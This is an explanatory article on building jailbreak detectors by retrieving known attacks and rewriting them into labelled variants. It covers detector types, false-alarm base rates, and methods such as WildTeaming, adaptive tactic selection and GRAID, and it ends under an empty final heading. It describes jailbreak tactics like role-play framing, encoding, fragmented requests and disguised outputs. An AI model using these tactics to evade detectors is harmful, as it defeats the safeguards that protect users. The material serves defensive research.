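# Generating Jailbreak Variants by Retrieval and Rewriting to Train and Test Safety Detectors

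## Jailbreak detectors and the shortage of real attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its safety rules forbid. Developers train their models to refuse requests for malware or chemical weapons, but that training misses some wordings, and people who want the forbidden help search for them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore run detectors, which are classifiers, probes or prompted models that flag jailbreaks or harmful content in a model's inputs or outputs.

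Developers need examples of attacks to build a jailbreak detector, but they rarely have enough real ones. They often generate more by retrieving known jailbreaks and having a language model rewrite them into many new labelled prompts. Whether generated attacks can replace real ones depends partly on how detectors work and how developers count their errors.

### What a jailbreak asks for, and how it asks

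A jailbreak has a harmful goal, which is the forbidden help, and a tactic, which is the way the prompt presents that goal. For a harmless example, suppose a library chatbot has a rule against revealing how novels end. A reader who wants the ending could claim to be a proofreader checking the last chapter, ask the chatbot to play the heroine writing to her sister a year later, or ask for the answer spelled backwards. These are three tactics for the same goal. A tactic can also serve more than one goal, since the reader could use the proofreader story to get an unpublished chapter.

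Real tactics are broadly similar. Kumari's *Explained* lists role-play, requests hidden by code, odd spelling or translation, and conversations that start with ordinary questions and gradually move to the restricted one.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They write a prompt as X = S(G, F), where G is the goal and F is the framing, their word for the tactic. In their account, the goal determines the rewards and penalties of complying, the framing determines how much each of these counts, and the model complies once the weighted total passes a learned threshold. They borrow this picture from the psychology of framing, and nobody has shown that models literally compute such a sum, but it helps explain how a new tactic can turn a refusal into an answer when the goal is unchanged.

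Separating goals from tactics is useful to anyone making data, because each goal can be paired with many tactics, so 50 goals and 40 tactics give up to 2,000 prompts. The real yield is lower because some goals do not fit some framings and the result is incoherent, as Farzam and colleagues point out. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between "exploit" and "payload". They study universal jailbreaks, which are reusable texts with a slot for any request.

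### Four kinds of detector

An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, often token by token (a word or piece of a word at a time), so the system can cut the answer off partway. Both are usually language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined one of each in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

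A classifier that sees only the prompt or only the output can miss an attack that is plain to someone who sees the whole conversation. An attacker can scatter fragments of a request through a long innocent text, or get the model to answer in harmless-looking substitute words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both problems at Anthropic and replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the prompt that produced it. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, although 2 is a small count for estimating a rate and the systems guarded different models.

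A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token as it processes text. The simplest design described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the sums over the whole prompt. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

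Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. In a test on cyber misuse by Kramár and colleagues, a simple averaging probe trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because averaging diluted the signal. A probe that averages over short windows of text and keeps the highest result missed about 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

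The fourth kind of detector is a prompted language model. A developer tells a general-purpose model what to flag, appends the text to be checked and takes the reply as the verdict. Fortune (2025) reported on OpenAI classifiers that apply a written policy in this way, so a company can change its rules by editing a document, whereas a conventional classifier would need new examples of violations and retraining. However, Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a second model as capable as the first on every request could double the cost of serving it.

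These categories overlap. "Input" and "output" describe what text a detector covers, while "probe" and "prompted model" describe how it works, so a probe can serve as an input classifier. Developers also combine detectors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, roughly 8%, to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. SecurityWeek describes a similar setup in OpenAI's research infrastructure, where activation classifiers check every sampled token and pass anomalies to automated investigators.

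### Counting a detector's errors

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. (Many papers report the false-negative rate, which is simply the share of attacks missed.)

A detector's false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts were used to measure it. In a test by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a detector, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.09% of legitimate security questions that superficially resemble attacks. Such questions are benign counterparts, meaning harmless prompts that resemble an attack in topic, tactic or style.

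Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it chooses to block a "safety margin", and says it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose a target refusal rate, tuning their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A prompted model answers only yes or no, but *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a usable score from the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its verdict.

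AUC (also written AUROC) is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold, from strictest to loosest. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, December 2024) reported an AUC of 0.871 for IBM's detectors on harmful-content benchmarks. The problem with AUC is that a deployed detector runs at one threshold, and much of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that produce more false alarms than any service could tolerate.

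Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help despite all safeguards, so it measures the whole system, including the guarded model's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier never flags the exchange and a grader also finds the answer harmful. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 attacks. Of the remaining 40, the model refuses 25, another 10 produce answers too garbled to use, and 5 succeed. The detection rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 5%. Some attacks do garble the model's answers. Two attacks that fragmented the request and disguised the output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

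A high detection rate can also make a system look safer than it is. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of slipping past the detector, someone who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt.

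### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1,000 of every 1,000,000 prompts are attacks, and that a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 8.7%. This share is the detector's precision. With a detection rate *d*, a false-positive rate *f* and attacks making up a share *p* of all prompts, it comes to

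$$\text{precision} = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

Catching every attack would raise the precision in the example only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

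Recent measurements support his view. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to recognize when an attacker has taken control of an agent, a model that acts through software tools. One detector had a fairly high AUC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

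The true rate of jailbreaks is uncertain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries of all kinds, not just jailbreaks, at roughly 8% of real traffic. At that rate, about 89% of the flags raised by the detector in the table would be correct. Piet and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks and found 54 among some 19,700 WildChat prompts, under 0.3%, though the true count may be higher because they inspected only prompts that had drawn a toxic answer. At 0.3%, about one in five of the same detector's flags would be correct.

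Developers therefore keep final refusals very rare. In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues' finished system flagged 0.05% of queries. Its first-stage probe flagged about 5.5%, which was acceptable because those exchanges went to a second classifier instead of being refused immediately.

### Why real attacks are scarce as training data

Rarity limits what a developer can collect. At the WildChat rate, gathering 10,000 real jailbreaks would mean searching about 3.6 million prompts.

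Most of that traffic is also private. Piet and colleagues wanted to test detectors on model providers' user data but ruled it out because of privacy restrictions. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) noted that frontier developers kept their safety training data private even when they released their models' weights. Outsiders who discover a jailbreak have few places to report it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier vendors with any concrete reporting route.

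Someone then has to label the samples collected, and people disagree about jailbreaks more than about most harmful content. Padhi and colleagues had three annotators label each sample independently. Agreement on prompts was 0.725 for jailbreaking, compared with 0.863 for violence and 0.894 for unethical behaviour. Existing datasets also need checking. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that one dataset had marked as jailbreaks and found 938 universal ones, only 72 of which included a harmful request. Many of the rest were long role-play stories, which fell outside their definition.

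Attack examples also become outdated. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023 and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels reversed most of this increase, but the researchers expect retraining to fail against an entirely new technique. Their figures cover jailbreaks from 2023, but the problem persists. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported fragmenting and disguising attacks that got past classifiers Anthropic had described only a year earlier.

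Even this record of real attacks is partly synthetic. Piet and colleagues' dataset contains roughly 3,900 jailbreaks, but the researchers made 3,000 of them by sampling repeatedly from 76 exploits and inserting harmful requests from other collections.

### From known attacks to new ones

Rewriting takes the same idea further. The developer first retrieves seeds, which are known examples that resemble the attacks of interest. A generator, which is a language model with its instructions, then rewrites the seeds into variants. It might give an old harmful goal a new tactic, or produce a benign counterpart that keeps the tactic and drops the harm. The developer then checks the variants, because rewriting can turn a malicious prompt into a harmless one that is still labeled "attack". Kramár and colleagues guard against this by having an automatic rater confirm that the model's response is harmful.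 The variants that pass go into the detector's training set, or into a test that measures what the detector misses.

A generator's text also has recurring patterns of wording, length and format (its generator style), which may distinguish its attacks from the harmless prompts in the same training set. A detector can then score well by recognizing that style but miss the same harmful goal when a person writes the prompt.

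## Retrieving known attacks and source texts

To rewrite old jailbreaks into new ones, a developer first has to find suitable old ones. A collection of known attacks can hold tens of thousands of prompts. Developers usually search it by meaning, because people word the same request in different ways and a keyword search misses many relevant prompts.

### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For example, "I can't open the jar" and "this lid is stuck" should get similar vectors, even though they share no words.

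The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (1, 0) and (3, 4), the numerator is 3 and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine is 0.6. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same.

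A nearest-neighbour search compares the query's vector with every stored vector and returns the K texts with the highest cosines. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from this search alone. The detector turns each incoming prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers, compares it with the vectors of 13,811 stored unsafe prompts, and blocks the prompt if the highest cosine reaches a threshold. It searches as prompts arrive, whereas a developer generating data runs the same kind of search beforehand and gives the retrieved texts to a generator.

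### Attacks, tactics or documents

The simplest thing to retrieve is a whole attack. It already combines a harmful goal with a tactic, so the generator has a complete example to work from. However, the variants tend to stay close to the original.

A developer can also store tactics separately from goals, as short descriptions such as "has a fictional character make the request". The developer can then pair any tactic with any goal, but a person or model must first identify the tactics each known attack uses, and mistakes at that step carry over into the variants.

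Ordinary documents provide varied subject matter but no harmful goal or jailbreak tactic. For the library chatbot that must not reveal how novels end, a generator that writes fifty proofreader stories without source texts will probably produce much the same proofreader each time. If each prompt includes a different catalogue entry, the stories will at least concern different books, publishers and genres. However, the generator must then add the goal and the tactic itself, and if it fails to do so, the text will be wrongly labelled as an attack.

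### SynthesizRR: ordinary documents as raw material

Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, tested the use of ordinary documents in detail on text classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and telling positive product reviews from negative ones. They did not test jailbreak detection, so their results show only how retrieval affects synthetic data in general.

Retrieval started with 50 labelled seeds per class, or 100 for tasks with only two classes. Each seed served as a search query against a large unlabelled collection, such as 15 million product descriptions or 30 million news articles. Each query returned K documents, so with K at 50, 200 seeds can return up to 10,000 documents.

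Divekar and Durrett then kept only documents whose cosine with the seed lay between 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose the seed's vector is (1, 0) and the search returns three documents:

| Document vector | Cosine with (1, 0) | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.98 | Dropped as too similar |
| (3, 4) | 0.60 | Kept |
| (1, 5) | 0.20 | Dropped as too different |

The upper bound removes likely copies of the seed, since rewriting a copy adds almost nothing to the dataset. The lower bound removes documents that have little to do with the seed, since a generator asked to turn one into an example of the seed's class may ignore the document or write something that does not fit the label.

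Next, a generator (mainly Llama-2 Chat 13B) rewrote each remaining document into a text with the seed's label. To produce politically biased news, for instance, it rewrote a news article with a slant. In the best-performing set-up, the prompt also included three demonstrations, each pairing a seed with a document the search had found for it. Finally, Divekar and Durrett trained a small classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large with 435 million parameters, on 2,000 to 8,000 of the resulting texts.

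SynthesizRR compared retrieval-based generation with few-shot generation, in which the same model saw 32 seeds and wrote new examples without any documents. For product reviews, the model without retrieval wrote a bland review of a hard drive with unclear instructions. Given the description of a laptop microphone, it wrote about the microphone's right-angled shape and some distortion when the user moved around. Across 8,000 reviews, few-shot generation mentioned 480 different organisations, compared with 2,718 for retrieval-based generation and 3,943 for human reviewers.

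Retrieval did not always produce varied wording, though. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a dataset repeat each other's phrases, so lower scores mean more variety. On news articles, human text scored 17.1 and versions of SynthesizRR scored between 23.7 and 34.2. On film reviews, human text scored 27.9 and SynthesizRR scored between 38.0 and 66.3.

Divekar and Durrett used MAUVE to measure how closely generated texts resemble human ones. MAUVE compares the overall distributions of the two sets of texts, and 100 is the best score. The table lists the MAUVE scores and the classifiers' accuracy, in per cent, on human-written test data.

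| Task | MAUVE, few-shot | MAUVE, SynthesizRR | Accuracy, seeds only | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, SynthesizRR | Accuracy, human data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News topic | 56.7 | 92.0 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| Biased news | 65.4 | 72.8 | 82.5 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| Headline topic | 60.3 | 87.9 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| Product category | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 81.5 |
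| Humour | 78.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 93.1 |
| Review sentiment | 69.2 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| Mean | 65.9 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 89.4 |

Retrieval made the texts much more like human writing on every task, but it barely improved the classifiers. Their mean accuracy was 1.3 points higher than with few-shot generation, 1.1 points higher than with the seeds alone and 8 points lower than with human data. On news topics, MAUVE rose from 56.7 to 92.0 while accuracy fell slightly. Developers cannot assume that more realistic variants will produce a better detector.

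On biased news, SynthesizRR did worse than simply training on the seeds. This result is probably the most relevant to jailbreaks, because in both cases the generator has to add a quality that the source document lacks. SynthesizRR also needs a large collection of documents reasonably close to the task, and Divekar and Durrett warn that it may not be worth the extra cost if the collection is poor.

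### WildTeaming: tactics from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* retrieved tactics instead. Its researchers started with two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and gave the prompts to a model with only light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer.

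The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to identify the plain request underneath each prompt in the whole set and list its tactics, including any that the 35 definitions did not cover. This gave 105,438 tactic descriptions, many of them different wordings of the same idea. The researchers embedded the tactics' definitions and grouped similar ones at a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters.

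These users' prompts contained 6.3 tactics each on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample from HH-RLHF, a widely used public safety dataset. That sample yielded only 66 clusters, but it had only 500 prompts, so comparing cluster counts exaggerates the gap.

To make new attacks, the researchers took a plain harmful request, drew between two and seven tactics at random, and had Mixtral-8×7B or GPT-4 rewrite the request accordingly. Two filters then removed variants that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with responses:

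| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain requests | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Requests rewritten with tactics | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The researchers used the dataset to train a model to refuse, not to train a separate detector. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on general instructions, with and without 200,000 WildJailbreak examples. On WildJailbreak's own test attacks, the added data cut the attack success rate from 71.0% to 1.7%. On a separate set of human-written jailbreak templates, the rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, which is still a large improvement but leaves a rate about eight times as high as on WildJailbreak's own attacks.

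The benign half of the dataset was essential. A model trained on all four types refused 1.6% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 54.4% for a model trained on only the harmful types.

Researchers still use the 2,000 harmful test prompts from WildJailbreak, but these seem to behave differently from jailbreaks that people write. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how changing the safety training data affects which prompts succeed. Vulnerability to each prompt before and after the change correlated at 0.82 on 1,212 human-written jailbreaks but only 0.39 on the WildJailbreak prompts. The researchers chose to split the prompts by source after seeing the data, and they tried only one alternative set of safety data, so the gap needs replication. If it holds up, a model's weak spots on prompts like WildJailbreak's depend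 heavily on which safety data it was trained on.

### Random and adaptive selection

WildTeaming draws its tactics at random, so it doesn't learn from earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) proposed a selector that does. They used WildTeaming's material, which has about 50,500 harmful goals and 13,311 tactics. One goal and two tactics can combine in more than 8 trillion ways, too many to try them all.

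In each trial, the system draws 500 combinations at random and represents each by the embeddings of its goal and tactics, with each embedding reduced from 768 numbers to 10. A small neural network, with about 2,200 weights in the one-tactic version, predicts how likely each combination is to succeed. The generator then writes an attack from the chosen combination, the target model replies, and a safety classifier (Llama Guard 2) classifies the attack as successful or not. The network updates its weights after every result.

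Always choosing the highest prediction would keep the system among combinations it already knows. Zymet and colleagues instead used Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve:

$$\hat r_k \sim \mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

Here μ is the network's prediction for combination k and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The system picks the combination with the highest drawn score. Suppose one combination has a prediction of 0.5 with σ = 0.05, and a less familiar one has 0.4 with σ = 0.2. Between these two, the system will pick the less familiar one about 31% of the time, despite its lower prediction.

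The system also blocks any exact combination that has succeeded once, so it must find similar combinations to keep succeeding. The embeddings matter because they help it do this. In one comparison, the selector learned faster and succeeded more often with embeddings from a model trained to place similar sentences together than with those from BERT, an older language model without that training.

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per setting against each of three open-weight models. One adaptive setting favoured exploration and another favoured whatever had already worked. These are the results for Llama-3-70B, with one tactic per attack:

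| Selection | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Distinct goals | Distinct tactics | Mean similarity between attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 8.8% | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Adaptive, exploratory | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Adaptive, aggressive | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The exploratory setting looks like a clear improvement on random selection, with more successes, more goals and almost the same similarity. The aggressive setting found five times as many successful attacks as random selection but used each successful goal about four times on average. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the adaptive system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate against all three models, but only the aggressive setting did so. The exploratory setting raised the success rate by 35% to 76%.

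Some of what the selector learned applied to other models. The aggressive version, trained only against Mistral-7B, succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B. This was well above random selection but well below the 45.0% it reached when trained on Llama itself.

For someone building a detector, the main gap in this work is that Zymet and colleagues measured the attacks but did not train a detector on them. More successful attacks may make better training data, but these experiments don't test this. The selector also learns from the safety classifier's mistakes, so if Llama Guard 2 wrongly marks a certain kind of harmless exchange as unsafe, the selector will direct more trials towards it. One example in the "financial fraud" cluster of successful requests is a question about a named executive's Bitcoin investments, which is not seriously harmful. Each run also takes a substantial 70 to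 120 GPU-hours, although random selection took about as long.

### Where retrieval fails

Duplicates are the most common problem. If a store contains fifty slightly edited copies of one attack, a search for the fifty nearest neighbours can return only those copies, and rewriting will then produce more of them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked for duplicates in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that many later datasets have drawn on. More than 45% of its entries had a near-identical partner at a similarity of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another popular set, had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85. Anyone can repeat the count, which matters because both researchers work at Labelbox, a data vendor with some commercial interest in finding fault with free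 datasets.

Golchin and Wetter also point out that no similarity threshold is generally accepted. WildTeaming merged tactics at 0.75, while Divekar and Durrett treated documents as possible duplicates only above 0.9. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the distribution of cosine similarities differs between embedding models. A developer who changes the embedding model should read some pairs near the old threshold before reusing that threshold.

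Prompts with different text can also share the same goal. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public attack set in which all the prompts make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A detector could score well on it after learning a single topic. The researchers therefore built a replacement with 850 different requests. Separating the goals from the rest of the prompts and comparing only the goals would expose this kind of repetition.

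Near-copies also cause problems when they appear in both the training and test data, because a detector can then pass the test by memorizing training examples. To check for this, *TAP* (2026) compared 144 held-out prompts with 2,851 training prompts. It found two with a cosine similarity above 0.90, and most of the others were below 0.65. The paper acknowledges that its model may still have benefited from patterns that run through the whole benchmark, which a search for near-copies would not reveal.

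Popular tactics can crowd out rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 stored attacks use an unusual tactic, 50 random draws will miss it about 60% of the time. Picking a cluster first and then an example from it gives each tactic an equal chance, if the clustering has separated the tactics properly. WildTeaming's collection is fairly varied, as its 20 largest clusters make up only a small part of the whole. But WildTeaming also found that tactics from small clusters often appeared alongside dominant ones, such as a fictional justification. A detector trained on such prompts might learn only the common tactic.

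Adaptive selection can make the crowding worse, because each success leads to more attempts of the same kind. In the aggressive runs against Mistral-7B, the mean similarity between successful goals rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 by the end, while in the exploratory run it stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. Even with exploration, four of the nine families of tactics that Zymet and colleagues identified on Llama-3-70B accounted for about 89% of the volume. The other families may work less well on that model, but a detector protecting several models would still need examples of them.

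The hardest retrieval failure to fix occurs when the store contains nothing similar to a new attack. A nearest-neighbour search always returns K results, however distant they are. If the search also requires a minimum similarity, it may return nothing, which at least makes it clear that the store has no close match.

The fixed store in Alanova and colleagues' detector worked well for familiar attacks but was of little use on more varied unsafe prompts. They translated test prompts from English into Russian, Chinese and Arabic and set a threshold meant to keep false positives at or below 1%. On a benchmark of attacks that mostly followed familiar templates, the detector caught between 78.5% and 91.9%, depending on the language. On the more varied set, it caught between 3.3% and 6.4%. That set includes plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, so it tests more than the detector's response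 to new tactics.

A larger store helps only up to a point, because harmless prompts also have closer neighbours in it. In a separate test at a looser threshold, Alanova and colleagues found that moving from a quarter of their store to the full set raised the detection rate on English prompts from 94.8% to 98.1%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 63.2% to 80.1%. A generator that uses the store as raw material avoids this trade-off but has the same gaps in coverage.

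Recombining stored tactics produces new attacks but doesn't fill those gaps. WildTeaming can produce combinations that no user ever tried, but all its tactics come from two collections of conversations, which its researchers acknowledge may not reflect everything real users do. They also collected an attack only if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply, so they would have missed any tactic that disguised both well enough. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own system and see continued value in methods that let a generator invent tactics from scratch.

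## Rewriting retrieved material into labelled variants

A generator can change a seed's harmful goal, its tactic or only its wording. It can also use distances between embeddings to steer toward text unlike anything already in the dataset. The variant usually inherits the seed's label. Each of these operations can fail in a different way.

| Operation | What stays the same | What changes | What can go wrong |
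|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Tactic | Harmful goal | The new goal does not fit the tactic |
| New tactic | Harmful goal | Tactic | The goal gets lost in the new framing |
| Surface change | Goal and tactic | Wording, spelling or length | The variant is almost a copy |
| Steered generation | Intended label | Position in embedding space | The text drifts to a different meaning |

### New goals and new tactics

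The generator changes the goal by keeping the seed's story and replacing the request inside it, as when the library's proofreader asks for an unpublished chapter instead of an ending. Jailbreak proliferation, which expands a few newly observed attacks into a training set, uses this kind of rewriting. The variants give a detector examples of one tactic used with many requests, but they add no new tactics.

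The reverse operation keeps the request and changes the tactic. The request for the ending stays, but the proofreader becomes a character in a play or a teacher preparing an exam. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) applied this operation to requests for malicious code. It started with 387 short phrases covering 13 kinds of malware, and a language model turned each phrase into one to five plain harmful requests. Filtering left 1,821 requests as seeds. For each seed, a model received five strategies drawn at random from a list of 17 and wrote up to three variants.

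This gave 5,430 variants out of a possible 5,463, so the model nearly always wrote all three. The random draw included each strategy for about 29% of the seeds, or about 536. A generator shown all 17 strategies every time might keep choosing the same few. Even with only five to choose from, the model could still favour some, so the variants may not use the strategies equally often.

Zhou and colleagues also generated 3,601 attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation, then fine-tuned code-writing models to refuse. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate rose from 60.0% to 88.5% on attacks from all the malware categories, and from 38.0% to 71.0% on logic bombs (malware that waits for a trigger), a category they had left out of training. On four public collections of malicious coding prompts, its mean refusal rate rose from 88.2% to 95.3%. The training data mixed plain requests,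 rewritten ones and conversations, so these gains can't be attributed to the new tactics alone. The model's scores on ordinary coding tasks hardly changed, but those tasks don't resemble attacks, so they don't test whether the model refuses harmless requests that do.

### Surface changes

Surface changes take the least work and are the least likely to make a label wrong. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) translated prompts into Spanish and back into English (back-translation), then replaced some words with synonyms. This order gave better accuracy in early experiments, which they attributed to back-translation simplifying the prompt and the synonyms restoring some variety.

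Scripts can make even simpler changes. For their detectors, Datta and Rajasekar (*JavelinGuard*, 2025) used scripts to swap or corrupt parts of known attacks. They combined the results with variants from a language model and edge cases written by people.

A surface change can still remove the tactic by accident. If a jailbreak depends on odd spelling, back-translation may correct the spelling and leave a plain harmful request. The label "harmful" would still be right, but the detector would learn nothing about that tactic from the variant.

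### GRAID: rebuilding seeds, then moving away from them

Steered generation starts by representing each example in the dataset as a point in embedding space. Another example adds little where there are already many points, so developers try to get the generator to write text that falls in sparse regions, where the detector has had little to learn from.

Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, developed a two-stage version at Capital One. In the first stage, they represented each seed by the sum of its token embeddings. They modified Llama 3.1 8B to accept this vector alongside an instruction naming the seed's category, and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the seed. The training loss, which the fine-tuning tries to make small, was

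$$\mathcal L=\text{cross-entropy}+3\sum_i w_i d_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Cross-entropy measures how poorly the model predicts the original text, and *d* is the distance between a generated token's embedding and the seed's vector. The weights *w* are largest for the nearest tokens. For a text with three tokens at distances 1, 2 and 4, the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the weighted distance is 1.36, compared with a plain average of 2.33. Rad and colleagues had tried comparing the seed's vector with the average of the generated tokens, but this made the model write very short texts.

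A sum of token embeddings doesn't record word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same sum. The model therefore cannot recover the seed exactly and writes something similar. This stage adds variety near existing seeds but does not reach empty regions of the embedding space, even though the paper describes targets spread across it.

The second stage moves further away. Mixtral-8x7B writes four new versions of each text by changing its words, grammar, length or tone, or by adding irrelevant material. Each version then has to pass three checks:

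- Its cosine similarity to the text it came from must not exceed 0.85.
- Mixtral, now acting as a judge, must give at least 90 out of 100 for the claim that the original label still applies.
- Mixtral must also give at least 90 for the claim that the version really uses one of the requested changes.

If a version fails, the judge explains why and the generator tries again, for up to five rounds of checking. On average, about three versions per text passed.

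Rad and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails and WildGuard, two public collections of harmful and harmless text. They grouped the harmful labels into four categories and took 600 examples per class. The first stage added 600 and the second added 1,200. They trained ModernBERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large classifiers on each version of the data. The table gives F1 averaged over the classes. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score between 0 and 1. In the last column, the 1,200 second-stage texts are a random sample that includes some that failed the checks.

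| Test set and classifier | Seeds only | First stage added | Both stages, checked | Both stages, unchecked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which stays close to the seeds. The second stage added between 0.01 and 0.04. Without the checks, it added nothing in two cases and made results worse in another, which is good evidence that filtering matters. However, the checks could reject a text for being too similar to its source as well as for having the wrong label, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

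The gains were also less uniform than the paper claims. On WildGuard, the first stage lowered overall accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75 with ModernBERT and to 0.77 with RoBERTa, though adding the second stage raised both to 0.80. The test covers harmful text in general, and Rad and colleagues even removed WildGuard prompts with very long words because such words often indicated jailbreaks outside their categories.

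The generator moved the attacks in embedding space but also changed their style, a side effect that matters for any detector trained this way. The accepted second-stage texts had much longer sentences than their source texts, with the average sentence length on BeaverTails rising from 14.5 to 25.9.

### IMAGINE: moving away from earlier variants

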